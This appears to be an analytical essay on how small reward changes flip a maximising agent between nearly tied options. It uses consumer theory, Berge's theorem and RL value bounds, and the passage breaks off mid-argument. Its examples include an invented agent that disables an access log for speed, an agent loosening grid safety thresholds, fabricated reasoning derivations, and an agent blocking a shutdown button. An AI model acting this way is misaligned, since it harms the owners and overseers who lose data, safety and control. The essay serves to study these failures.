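# When a tiny reward change flips an agent between near-perfect substitutes

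## What makes two options perfect substitutes for an agent?

Perfect substitutes are goods or options that an agent will exchange for one another at a constant rate, so that only the total they yield affects its choice. The term comes from consumer theory, the part of economics that models how people spend a budget, and a textbook example is two brands of salt. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because designers often build software agents that give each option a single score and choose the highest. If two options score almost the same, a very small change in the score can make the agent switch from one to the other. When only one of them harms somebody, a small correction or mistake in the score may determine whether the harm occurs. This argument draws on demand theory, contract theory, the mathematics of optimal choice and recent work on training AI systems.

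### Reward, proxy and maximiser

In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, designers attach a number, the reward, to what an agent brings about, and the training process adjusts the agent so that it earns more. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the reward as a function r that assigns a number r(o) to each outcome o. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for acting. If policy π leads to outcome o with probability ρ(o | π), its expected reward is

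Σ ρ(o | π) · r(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest reward (or expected reward, where chance plays a part), however small the lead. A lead of 0.02 decides the matter as firmly as a lead of 2,000. Only an exact tie leaves the choice open, and some further rule must then settle it; Marklund and colleagues number the possibilities in advance and let the lowest number win.

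Designers can seldom write down everything they care about. The true reward is the score that would count all of it, and the proxy reward is the score they give the agent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives the examples of a sensor reading that stands in for a physical state and a classifier's score that stands in for an outcome. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large language models build the proxy from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or automatic checks. In each case the agent optimises the proxy, whether or not it matches what the designers intended.

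The reward error of an option is its proxy reward minus its true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a proxy misspecified whenever it ranks options differently from the true reward. A maximiser's choice depends on this ranking, so overrating every option by 5 doesn't change the choice, but overrating a single option by a fraction of a point might.

### The latency example

In an invented example, a software agent has to bring an online service under a latency target, a limit on how long the service takes to answer a request. It has two options. Option H, the harmless one, is to rewrite a slow database query. Option X, the harmful one, is to switch off an access log, which records who has opened which data. The service answers faster without having to write that log.

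The proxy reward depends on whether the agent hits the target and how quickly it finishes. The agent gets 10.00 for H and 10.02 for X, because flipping a switch takes less time than rewriting a query. But the owner of the service needs the log, and losing it is 50 worse for the owner on the same scale, which the proxy reward doesn't include.

| Option | Proxy reward | Owner's loss | True reward |
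|---|---|---|---|
| H: rewrite the slow query | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| X: switch off the access log | 10.02 | 50 | −39.98 |

Before any penalty, the harmful option, X, earns 0.02 more reward than the harmless option, H. This difference is the reward gap. On the true reward, H leads by 49.98. H and X therefore form a near-tie, meaning that their rewards differ by very little compared with what is at stake for people. Here the gap is one part in 2,500 of those stakes.

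The example also fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. A proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. The paper also points out that hackability alone doesn't determine whether the agent's eventual policy does serious damage. If the owner's loss from X were 0.05 instead of 50, the proxy would be just as hackable, but the damage would be minor.

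The numbers are invented, but the pattern has parallels. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 40 simulated work tasks, each with a performance indicator to meet. Depending on the model, between 0.0% and 62.8% of runs broke ethical, legal or safety constraints. These tests do not isolate near-ties. In one scenario, a clinical trial requires 50 eligible patients but honest screening yields only 30, so the dishonest route scores much better on the indicator. In the latency example, by contrast,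 both routes reach the target and differ only slightly in the time they save.

### What consumer theory means by the term

In consumer theory, an indifference curve joins all the bundles of goods that a person likes equally well. Its slope gives the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good the person would give up for one more unit of the other and be equally well off. Oregon State University's *Preference and Indifference Curves* explains that a liking for variety makes these curves bow inwards. A student who has had only sandwiches all week will trade a lot of them for a few burritos, but will trade closer to one for one once he has a fair number of both.

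With perfect substitutes the rate never moves. For most people a teaspoon of Morton salt is as good as a teaspoon of Diamond Crystal, so five teaspoons of each are worth exactly as much to them as ten of either brand, and the indifference curve is a straight line. Macmillan's *The Curvature of Indifference Curves* gives the general form, a linear utility function, which with q₁ and q₂ for the amounts of the two goods reads

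U = a·q₁ + b·q₂.

Here a and b are the utility that one more unit of each good adds. U stays the same along an indifference curve, so any exchange must satisfy a·Δq₁ + b·Δq₂ = 0, which gives Δq₂/Δq₁ = −a/b. Neither q₁ nor q₂ appears in this ratio, so the person trades at the same rate whether she has a lot of a good or almost none. Macmillan's *Using Indifference Curves* defines perfect substitutes by this independence from quantities.

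Two options are perfect substitutes for an agent if it will always trade one for the other at a constant rate, even if it values them very differently. Macmillan's example is a shopper who cares only about the total amount of tortilla chips and will always swap one 12-ounce bag for four 3-ounce bags. The bags are perfect substitutes, yet she clearly prefers a large one to a small one. For H and X, the rate is both constant and very close to one for one.

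According to the same textbook passage, only the ratio of a to b matters for choice. Weights of 1 and 4, for example, produce the same indifference curves as weights of 40 and 160. Similarly, if the designers multiplied every reward in the latency example by 100, the agent would make the same choices, but the reward gap would grow from 0.02 to 2. Whether a reward change is small therefore depends on the scale of the other rewards.

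Designers who want an AI agent to serve several objectives commonly use a linear utility function, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, presents this weighted sum as the canonical example of a utility function. Adding the objectives makes them perfect substitutes, since enough of one can make up for a shortage of another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises the practice for allowing this, because many slightly positive scores can mask one that is dangerously low. In the latency example, the problem arises earlier, because the sum leaves out the log entirely.

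### Splitting time and choosing once

The economics above concerns quantities, and an agent may or may not be able to divide its effort between H and X.

Suppose first that it can. The agent has 100 hours of latency work to do across many services and may split them between the two methods, with the two rewards read as earnings per hour. If it spends h hours on H and x hours on X, its total reward is

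U = 10.00·h + 10.02·x, with h + x = 100.

The agent's marginal rate of substitution is 10.02/10.00, or 1.002, so an hour of X is worth as much to it as an hour and seven seconds of H. Spending all 100 hours on H earns 1,000, an even split earns 1,001, and spending them all on X earns 1,002. If the owner loses 50 for each hour of X, the losses are 0, 2,500 and 5,000. Because its utility is linear, the agent puts all its time into whichever activity earns more. An agent with sufficiently bowed indifference curves would keep doing some of both. Macmillan's *Consumer Choice Between Perfect Substitutes* shows the same complete switch in a shopper's basket of cookies after a small change in price.

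Now suppose there is one service and one decision, in which the agent either rewrites the query or switches off the log. It can't mix the two, so the shape of its indifference curves doesn't matter. Even an agent with a strong taste for variety would have to pick one. The flip then requires only that the agent score each option and choose the one with the higher score.

Straight lines reappear if the agent can randomise. If it takes X with probability p and H otherwise, its expected reward is 10.00 + 0.02·p. This increases linearly with p, so always taking X gives the highest expected reward.

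Confusing the two cases leads people to raise objections against the wrong one. The objection that real activities have diminishing returns, so that the first hours of each are worth more than the last, is a good answer to the 100-hour version but doesn't apply to the single decision about the log.

### Equal for the agent, far apart for people

Whether two options are perfect substitutes depends on the preferences of the agent choosing between them. Aquafina and Dasani bottled water are perfect substitutes, as Macmillan observes, for people who do not care about the brand, but not for people who do. Substitutability can also change for the same person. A consumer who is short of food may treat bananas and strawberries as nearly interchangeable sources of calories, but want a mix of the two once she has plenty.

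The service's owner would never regard H and X as interchangeable, but the agent's reward counts only speed of response and speed of work, and the options barely differ on those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this situation in general terms. People care about L attributes, the proxy covers only J of them (J < L), and the rest are "unmentioned attributes". In their illustration, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle for a proxy made of ad revenue and engagement quality.

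The access log is an unmentioned attribute in this sense, like the brand for the indifferent buyer of water. The buyer loses nothing by ignoring the brand, but the agent's indifference to the log harms someone else. The agent also can't be counted on to leave an unmentioned attribute alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that attributes compete for limited resources, as the log does with speed of response, and prove that if an agent's optimisation of the proxy settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

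If the designers added the owner's loss to the proxy, X would score −39.98 and the near-tie would disappear, even though the query and the log stayed the same. So we can learn something about an agent's reward from how close two options are for it, but very little about how similar their effects are.

### The argument in short

Designers who cannot put the full loss into the reward, or have not thought to, may still subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent takes the harmful option. A penalty of 0.03 lowers the reward for X from 10.02 to 9.99, just below the reward for H. The switch point, the penalty at which the two options score the same, is 0.02. The margin, the penalty minus the reward gap, is 0.01.

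When two options have nearly equal rewards, a maximiser takes the one that scores higher, even if the lead is tiny and the options affect people very differently. A penalty on the harmful option that is slightly larger than its lead is therefore enough to make the agent switch to the harmless one. The agent will also switch back if a further error in the reward favours the harmful option by slightly more than the harmless option's new lead.

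In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) makes a similar argument about language models trained by reinforcement learning. Xu argues that when a reward model assigns nearly equal value to several actions, even tiny perturbations can change behaviour abruptly, and that designers can exploit these jumps to steer a model with small penalties or bonuses. The formal proof of the jump, however, assumes an exact tie.

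This raises the questions of how reliable penalties are and how robust the good outcome is to errors in the reward. A penalty of 0.03 works because the gap happens to be 0.02, and designers who do not know the gap cannot tell whether they have subtracted enough. The resulting margin is 0.01, so a new error of 0.02 in favour of X raises its proxy reward to 10.01, and the owner loses 50 again. But the proxy still overrated X by 49.97 after the penalty, so the original mistake was almost unchanged. It is therefore not obvious that the small error is to blame for the large loss.

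## Why can a tiny change in reward flip the whole choice?

Suppose the designers of the latency agent don't know how far ahead X is, so they raise the penalty on X a little at a time. At a penalty of 0.019, X earns 10.001 against 10.00 for H, and the agent still switches off the access log. At a penalty of 0.021, X earns 9.999, and the agent rewrites the slow query instead. This 0.002 increase in the penalty lowers the agent's reward by only 0.001, but it cuts the owner's loss from 50 to zero.

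| Penalty on X | Reward for H | Reward for X | Choice | Reward collected | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.000 | 10.020 | X | 10.020 | 50 |
| 0.010 | 10.000 | 10.010 | X | 10.010 | 50 |
| 0.019 | 10.000 | 10.001 | X | 10.001 | 50 |
| 0.020 | 10.000 | 10.000 | either | 10.000 | 50 or 0 |
| 0.021 | 10.000 | 9.999 | H | 10.000 | 0 |
| 1.000 | 10.000 | 9.020 | H | 10.000 | 0 |

The agent collects whichever of the two rewards is larger. With p for the penalty, that is

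V(p) = max(10.00, 10.02 − p).

V falls one for one with the penalty until the penalty reaches the switch point, 0.02, then levels off without a jump. An engineer who plotted only the agent's reward against the penalty would see the slope flatten, but couldn't tell from the plot that the agent had stopped switching off access logs.

The flip barely changes how much reward the agent gets, because it happens exactly where the two options are worth the same to the agent.

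A change in the penalty affects the choice only if it crosses the switch point. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.019 doesn't help the owner, and neither does raising it from 0.021 to 1.

### Moving all the hours at once

The agent that divides 100 hours between the two methods behaves in the same way. If it spends x hours on X and the rest on H, and the penalty applies to each hour of X, its total reward is

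U = 10.00·(100 − x) + (10.02 − p)·x = 1,000 + (0.02 − p)·x.

The agent's choice depends only on the sign of 0.02 − p, where p is the penalty. At a penalty of 0.019, each hour moved from H to X adds 0.001 to the agent's total, so it moves all 100 hours and earns 1,000.1. At 0.021, each hour moved would lower the total by 0.001, so the agent spends no time on X and earns 1,000. This small increase in the penalty cuts the owner's loss from 5,000 to zero. At exactly 0.02, every split of the hours between H and X earns the agent 1,000.

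Economists call this outcome a corner solution, in which the best choice lies at the edge of what is possible and includes none of one good. In the more usual interior solution, a shopper buys some of each good and stops where one more unit of either is worth no more than what she would give up to get it. The latency agent stops at 100 hours of X only because it has no more hours to move.

The word "corner" comes from the geometry. *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Trinity College Dublin, takes a square with corners at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and scores each point as u times its horizontal coordinate plus v times its vertical one. When u and v are both positive, the best point is the corner (1, 1). If v stays positive and u is zero, all the points along the top edge tie, and if u is negative, the best point is the next corner, (−1, 1).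 So if v is close to 1 and u goes from 0.001 to −0.001, the best point moves the whole length of the edge, a distance of 2, while the best score dips by 0.001 and then returns to its original value.

### What Berge's maximum theorem guarantees

The French mathematician Claude Berge proved a general theorem about this pattern in 1959. It covers any problem in which someone picks the highest-scoring option and the scores depend on an adjustable number, such as a penalty. Berge assumed that the score varies continuously with the option and the number, and that the menu of options doesn't change abruptly when the number changes. He also assumed that the menu is compact, a technical condition that ensures there is a best option and that every finite menu meets.

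Under these conditions, the best achievable score is continuous in the penalty. A small enough change in the penalty keeps the change in the score below any chosen size, however small.

The set of best options has a weaker property, upper hemicontinuity. For a finite menu, this means that if an option is among the best at every penalty in a sequence that approaches a limit, it is also among the best at the limit. X is best at penalties of 0.019, 0.0199, 0.01999 and so on, so it must be among the best at 0.02. H is best at penalties just above 0.02, so it must also be among the best at 0.02, where the two tie.

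To be fully continuous, the set of best options would also need to be lower hemicontinuous, which means that an option among the best at the limit must also be among the best at nearby penalties, or have a close neighbour that is. H doesn't meet this requirement. It is among the best at a penalty of 0.02, but at 0.01999 it trails X by 0.00001 and drops out of the set. The set is therefore {X} below the switch point, {H, X} at it and {H} above it.

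So a small change in the rewards can abruptly remove an option from the best set, but it can only add one that was already close to the top. Xu calls this a form of "outer" stability. If the latency agent had a third option, such as restarting the server, with a reward of 4.00, no small change in the rewards could make the agent choose it.

Berge's theorem allows the best option to jump but doesn't require it to. If the agent can mix the options and its score strictly favours mixtures, there is one best mixture, and it changes continuously with the reward. But a linear reward doesn't strictly favour mixtures, and the agent can't mix options when it makes a single decision about a log.

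Economists use the theorem to describe what people buy. A lecture from Trinity College Dublin states that the highest utility a household can afford varies continuously with prices and wealth, while the set of bundles that achieve it is upper hemicontinuous. The household's utility function has to be continuous, strictly increasing and quasiconcave (a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two). The linear utility function of perfect substitutes meets all three conditions. If two brands of salt cost the same and one goes up by a cent, a shopper who switches to the other pays no more than before.

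Two small examples in Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, show why the condition about the menu matters. In one, an agent on a grid earns a reward of c·x, where x is its horizontal position. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so its best policy flips at c = 0, where it has almost nothing to gain or lose. In the other, a treadmill stands between the agent and a room with a reward of 10. The agent can get into the room if it is faster than the treadmill, and otherwise it gets a reward of 1 elsewhere. A slight increase in the treadmill's speed can take the room off the menu, which flips the policy and lowers the agent's reward by 9. A flip that loses the agent almost no reward is thus typical of small changes in reward, but not of small changes in the agent's surroundings.

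Ingebrand and colleagues conclude that the best policy tends to be a piecewise continuous function of the reward, with few breaks. They add that one can contrive exceptions, though they have not observed any in practice.

### When rewards arrive over many steps

The latency agent has so far made one decision and received one reward. Agents in reinforcement learning usually take a sequence of actions, and each action can affect rewards much later. Xu analyses this case by following a change in the reward to the value of each action, then to the set of best actions, and finally to the policy.

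The analysis needs a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. The action value Q(s, a) is what the agent can expect in total if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

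Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)].

In this equation, called the Bellman equation, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over possible next situations. A maximiser takes the action with the highest Q in each situation. For a single decision, Q equals the reward.

Now let two reward functions differ by at most δ for every action in every situation, and let D be the largest difference between the action values they produce. According to the Bellman equation, this difference has two parts: at most δ from the immediate reward and at most γ·D from everything that follows. So D ≤ δ + γ·D, which rearranges to

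D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

Xu presents this bound as a standard result of dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions in sequence. The bound shrinks in proportion to the change in reward, so action values can't jump. But the bound can be much larger than the reward change itself. At γ = 0.99, the divisor 1 − γ is 0.01, so an error of 0.001 at each step can move an action value by up to 0.1, which is five times the gap of 0.02 between X and H.

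Suppose that, in the latency example, the system that measures response times gives the agent 0.001 too much reward per step when the access log isn't running, starting with the step in which the agent switches it off. Nobody would notice an error of this size in a single reading, but over time it adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the value of X. The designers' penalty of 0.03 put H ahead by 0.01, but they apply it only once, while the error recurs and exceeds H's lead within eleven steps.

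The full 0.1 is a worst case. It requires an error in the same direction at every step, since errors that go up and down largely cancel. The error must also favour one option over the other. If the measured reward were 0.001 too high at every step whether or not the log was running, the values of X and H would both rise by 0.1 and the choice would stay the same.

Long sequences are normal for the systems Xu has in mind. In Xu's description of a language model, the situation is the text so far and each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. An answer of a few paragraphs therefore takes several hundred actions.

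### What happens at a tie

Xu uses Berge's theorem to go from the action values to the set of best actions. As described above, the values change smoothly, but an action can drop out of the set at once. This abrupt change comes from the agent picking the maximum, not from any break in the reward.

Xu then proves that the policy varies continuously with the reward where the best action is unique, both for the reward in question and for all rewards close enough to it. If there are only finitely many actions, the policy doesn't vary at all across those rewards. An agent can't move gradually from rewriting a query to switching off a log, so if its choice can't jump, it has to stay the same. Xu expects "minor, predictable changes in text generation" from a language model in this stable regime. But a model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so if it maximised reward exactly, a small enough change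 in the reward wouldn't change its text at all.

This continuity result doesn't help much in a near-tie, because it doesn't specify how small a reward change must be to preserve the choice. The original proxy reward has a unique best action, X, with a lead of 0.02. With a penalty of 0.03, the unique best action is H, with a lead of 0.01. The policy is continuous at both rewards, yet the choices are opposite. As the penalty rises from 0 to 0.03, X's lead passes through zero, where the two options tie. A proof about exact ties is therefore relevant to near-ties, even if a designer never hits an exact tie in practice.

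Xu proves that the policy jumps at a tie by constructing a series of rewards that get ever closer to the original one but always lead to a different choice. In the latency example, H and X tie when the penalty is exactly 0.02. Suppose the agent breaks ties by picking H.

1. Raise the action value of X by a small amount ε and leave the value of H alone. Any other action value may rise too, but by no more than ε.
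2. Find a reward function that produces these new values. The Bellman equation, solved for the reward, supplies one: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]. Each reward function has exactly one set of optimal action values, so the values under this reward must be the ones from the previous step.
3. Check how far the new reward is from the old one. It differs by at most (1 + γ)·ε for any action in any situation. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.00199.
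4. Compare the options. X now beats H by ε. Any option that trailed X before still trails it by at least as much, because X has risen by the full ε and the other option by no more than that. X is therefore the only best action.

The argument works for every positive ε, however small. As ε shrinks toward 0, the new reward approaches the old one, but the agent still takes X. At ε = 0 it takes H. If the rule for ties had picked X, the same argument with X and H swapped would produce the opposite jump.

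For a single decision, the effect is obvious because designers can add ε directly to the reward for X. For long sequences, we need the action values. Changing the reward at one step also changes the value of every earlier action that might lead there, so it would be hard to work out the consequences by going forwards.

Xu shows that choosing at random among tied options makes the jump smaller but does not remove it. If m actions tie, the agent chooses each with probability 1/m. An arbitrarily small bonus for one of them raises its probability to 1, an increase of (m − 1)/m. With H and X, the probability of switching off the log rises from one half to 1. With ten tied options, the probability of the favoured one rises by 90 percentage points. Xu also proves that the agent's behaviour changes smoothly if it randomises between nearly tied options as well.

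The same construction can be used to steer a model. Xu proves that for any two tied actions and any ε, some reward function within ε of the original makes one of them strictly better than the other. In one of Xu's examples, a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it uses free text or a structured format, and a small bonus for the structured format makes the model "snap" to it. In another, a model can reach the same correct answer by long or short reasoning, and a small penalty on length leaves only the shortest reasoning in the best set.

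But this result guarantees only that some small change will break the tie in the desired direction. A bonus of 0.01 for both H and X, for example, would leave them tied. The result also applies equally to either action, so a stray error that favours the harmful option can break the tie as easily as a deliberate bonus for the harmless one.

### How large a lead is safe?

Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, uses the action gap to determine how far an agent has to be from a tie before its choice is safe. The action gap is the value of the best action in a given situation minus the value of the runner-up. Unlike the reward gap, it can't be negative. In the latency example, the action gap is 0.02 in favour of X without a penalty and 0.01 in favour of H with a penalty of 0.03.

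Suppose every action value changes by at most ε. In the worst case, the best action loses ε while the runner-up gains ε, so the gap between them narrows by 2ε. Pokou concludes that the choice can change only where the action gap is 2ε or less. With the penalty of 0.03 in place, the choice of H is therefore safe as long as both values move by less than 0.005. An error that affects X alone would have to reach 0.01 before the choice could change, because H keeps its value.

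This guarantee covers changes in action values, but designers usually make their mistakes in the reward. Under Xu's bound, a reward error of at most δ per step changes the action values by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if the action gap is larger than 2δ/(1 − γ). The figures below are for an error of 0.001 per step.

| Discount factor γ | Largest change in an action value | Choice is safe if the action gap exceeds |
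|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single decision) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 2 |

A lead of 0.02 is ten times what the agent needs in a single decision but only a tenth of what it needs at γ = 0.99. Whether two options are nearly tied depends on how long the consequences last as well as on the difference in their rewards. The thresholds describe worst cases. If the action gap is below the threshold, an error of this size could flip the choice, but whether it does depends on which option the error favours.

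Pokou's result also limits the argument, because small changes leave most clear-cut decisions untouched. Pokou pictures the possible situations as a map, divided into regions by the action the agent takes in each. If the action values vary continuously across the map, the action gap is zero along the borders between regions. A small disturbance can shift a border slightly, but it doesn't change the agent's choice where one action is well ahead.

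When designers raise a penalty step by step, the map reduces to a line. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a similar result for trading average reward off against its variability. It shows that as one number in the objective varies, that number's range divides into intervals on which the best policy stays the same, separated by what the paper calls critical points.

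The latency agent would have several such points if it looked after several services. Suppose it maintains three, and switching off the log earns more reward than keeping it on by 0.02 at the first, 0.50 at the second and 3.00 at the third. A single penalty that applies to all three then has a switch point at each of those values. A penalty of 0.03 keeps the log on at the first service, where the options nearly tie, but leaves the other two logs off. Raising the penalty to 0.49 changes nothing further.

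## How do harmful and harmless options come to be nearly tied?

The penalty of 0.03 kept the log on only at the service where the two options earned nearly the same reward. If rewards could be any numbers, such a near tie would look like a coincidence.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the mathematical form of this objection. An agent's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each situation, weighted by the time it spends there. Two courses of action that differ in these times can tie only if the rewards satisfy one exact equation. The rewards that satisfy it form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of all possible rewards. This slice has no volume, so a reward function drawn from any continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion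 by varying the agent's environment. Each environment has a single best policy, except for a set of environments with measure zero, which also has no volume. According to *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a small random disturbance to the rewards almost surely leaves just one best action.

These results concern exact ties, but the argument about penalties needs only near-ties. If the rewards for H and X are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that they are equal is zero, but the probability that they are within 0.02 of each other is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Small random changes to tied rewards also leave them nearly tied. If H and X both earn 10 and each reward then changes randomly by at most 0.001, one will almost surely be ahead, but by no more than 0.002.

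Designers also don't pick rewards at random. The theorem treats the rewards for a service with its log on and with its log off as separate numbers, which would almost never be equal. But a designer who leaves the log out of the reward makes them equal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which proves that the best course of action is almost always unique, also mentions the extreme exception, in which every situation earns the same reward and so every course of action is optimal.

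### Many options close to the top

An agent with more options is more likely to have two good ones that score almost the same. Suppose it has N options with independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1. The rewards divide this interval into N + 1 gaps, counting the one below the lowest reward and the one above the highest. *Spacings Around An Order Statistic* (2017) uses the fact that these gaps are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two doesn't change the probabilities. The gaps therefore have the same average length, which is 1/(N + 1) because they add up to 1. The best option's lead over the second best is one of these gaps, so its average shrinks as N grows.

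The probability that the lead is larger than some number g is (1 − g)^N, which gives the last column below.

| Number of options | Average lead | Chance that the lead is below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 86% |
| 999 | 0.001 | over 99.9% |

*A Spacing Estimator* (2026) shows that the average lead among N options with rewards between a and b is (b − a)/(N + 1). If the latency agent's rewards ranged from 0 to 10, it would need 499 options for the average lead to be 0.02. The paper's variance formula gives a standard deviation nearly equal to the average, so individual leads vary a lot. With 999 options, about one lead in ten is less than a tenth of the average.

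A near-tie between two harmless options poses no risk to the owner of the service, so the relevant gap is between the best harmful option and the best harmless one. This gap is usually larger than the one between the top two options overall. Suppose 99 of the 999 options are harmful. The best of 99 uniform rewards averages 99/100, or 0.990, and the best of the other 900 averages 900/901, or about 0.999. The average gap is therefore about 0.009, which is nine times the lead in the table but still small.

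The assumption that rewards are independent can fail. An agent may have 900 ways to rewrite a query that differ only in variable names and earn practically the same reward, so they amount to one option. If 99 ways of switching off the log are just as alike, the agent has two independent rewards rather than 999, and the average gap between them is a third of the range. But dependence can also bring harmful and harmless options closer together. H and X score alike because both bring the service under the same target.

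The calculation also depends on rewards being capped at 1, because the best options cluster just below the cap. If rewards followed an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, the best option's average lead over the second best would equal the average reward, however many options there were. Such clustering is therefore more plausible when the reward has a maximum that many options can approach, for example when the agent gets no extra reward for beating a target.

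### Rewards that count only success

The simplest reward with a maximum takes two values. Many developers train language models on mathematics and programming with an automatic check that gives 1 to a correct output and 0 to any other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what a model can learn from such a reward.

Dymetman treats a model as a probability distribution over outputs, so its expected reward is the probability that its output passes the check. If at least two outputs pass, infinitely many distributions have the maximum expected reward of 1, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy. The model can always produce the first output, always produce the second, or mix them in any proportion. A training method that only raises expected reward has no basis for selecting among these distributions.

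More elaborate methods can leave the tie in place. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms, with binary rewards, amount to gradient ascent on an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the function is the arcsine of the square root of that probability. Any such function gives the same value to two models that are equally likely to be correct.

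If the latency agent's reward depended only on whether the service hits its target, H and X would both earn 1. They would tie exactly, without any numerical coincidence, because every successful method earns the same reward. Xu describes a similar tie in reasoning. A model that works out an answer earns the same reward as one that guesses it and then fabricates a plausible derivation, because the reward depends only on the answer. Xu also argues that ties are common in language generally, because several words or phrases can continue a text equally well.

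Designers often add smaller terms to this kind of reward, like the extra 0.02 that X earns for finishing sooner, and these terms turn exact ties into near-ties. A length penalty would similarly favour a fabricated derivation over a longer honest one.

To be nearly tied, the methods must also succeed about equally often. If H hits the target 90% of the time and X 99% of the time, their expected rewards are 0.09 apart. If the agent improves at both, to 99.8% and 99.9%, the gap falls to 0.001. A more capable agent may therefore face more near-ties, at least on tasks it can do honestly.

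### How the base model settles the tie

Developers commonly add a term that keeps the model close to the base model, the version from which this stage of training starts. They subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With a(y) for the base model's probability of output y and r(y) for its reward, the best distribution is then proportional to

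a(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Every passing output has the same reward, so the exponential factor is the same for all of them and their relative probabilities don't change. As β approaches zero, the probability of the failing outputs approaches zero too, leaving what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to outputs that pass.

Suppose the base model rewrites the query in 60% of its attempts, switches off the log in 20% and fails in the other 20%. The filtered model rewrites the query 75% of the time and switches off the log 25% of the time, which is the same three-to-one ratio. The KL term resolves the degeneracy by picking out one distribution, but that distribution depends on how often the base model took each option. If the base model often took the harmful option, the filtered model will too.

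Dymetman doubts that training reaches the filtered model in practice, since a real model can't represent every distribution. When β is small, even a slight advantage in the success rate outweighs closeness to the base model. A language model can memorise one passing output much more easily than it can reproduce the right probabilities for all of them, so Dymetman expects training to collapse onto a few outputs. This is a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem. In a small example that illustrates it, the outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match pass. But the model chooses each token using only the one before, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. Training puts 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token at β = 0.2, and on just one sequence at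 β = 0.1. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six passing sequences that training almost abandons.

If the same thing happened in the latency example, the agent could end up using one method for nearly every service, and which one might depend on how easily the model can represent it. Switching off a log takes a single command, which could make that method more likely. Some developers drop the KL term altogether, as Dymetman notes, and then even the base model's habits have no formal role in breaking the tie.

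### Ties that designers create on purpose

Some proposals for controlling AI systems deliberately make two outcomes equally good for the agent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose overseers will blow it up if it turns against them. If the explosion would greatly reduce the AI's utility, the AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. If it valued the explosion as highly as successfully turning against them, Armstrong argues, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, because a plan without that step is simpler. The proposal relies on a near-tie, so that the slight disadvantage of interfering is enough to make the AI choose the harmless option.

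Armstrong creates the tie by adjusting the utility of every outcome in which the event happens. He subtracts the average utility the AI would expect if the event happened and adds the average it would expect if the event didn't, which makes the two averages equal. Designers can do this without understanding what the AI wants, as long as they can inspect and change its utility function.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to a shutdown button. In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent earns its normal reward if they don't press the button and a separate reward for shutting down if they do. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to prevent the press if the shutdown reward is low enough, and an incentive to cause it if that reward is high enough.

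An invented example shows how exact the compensating reward has to be. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 to the agent, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of c if they do. If the agent does nothing, it expects 50 + 0.5·c. If it blocks the button, which reduces its reward by 0.01, it gets 99.99. The agent does better by doing nothing when c is 100, but it blocks the button when c is below 99.98.

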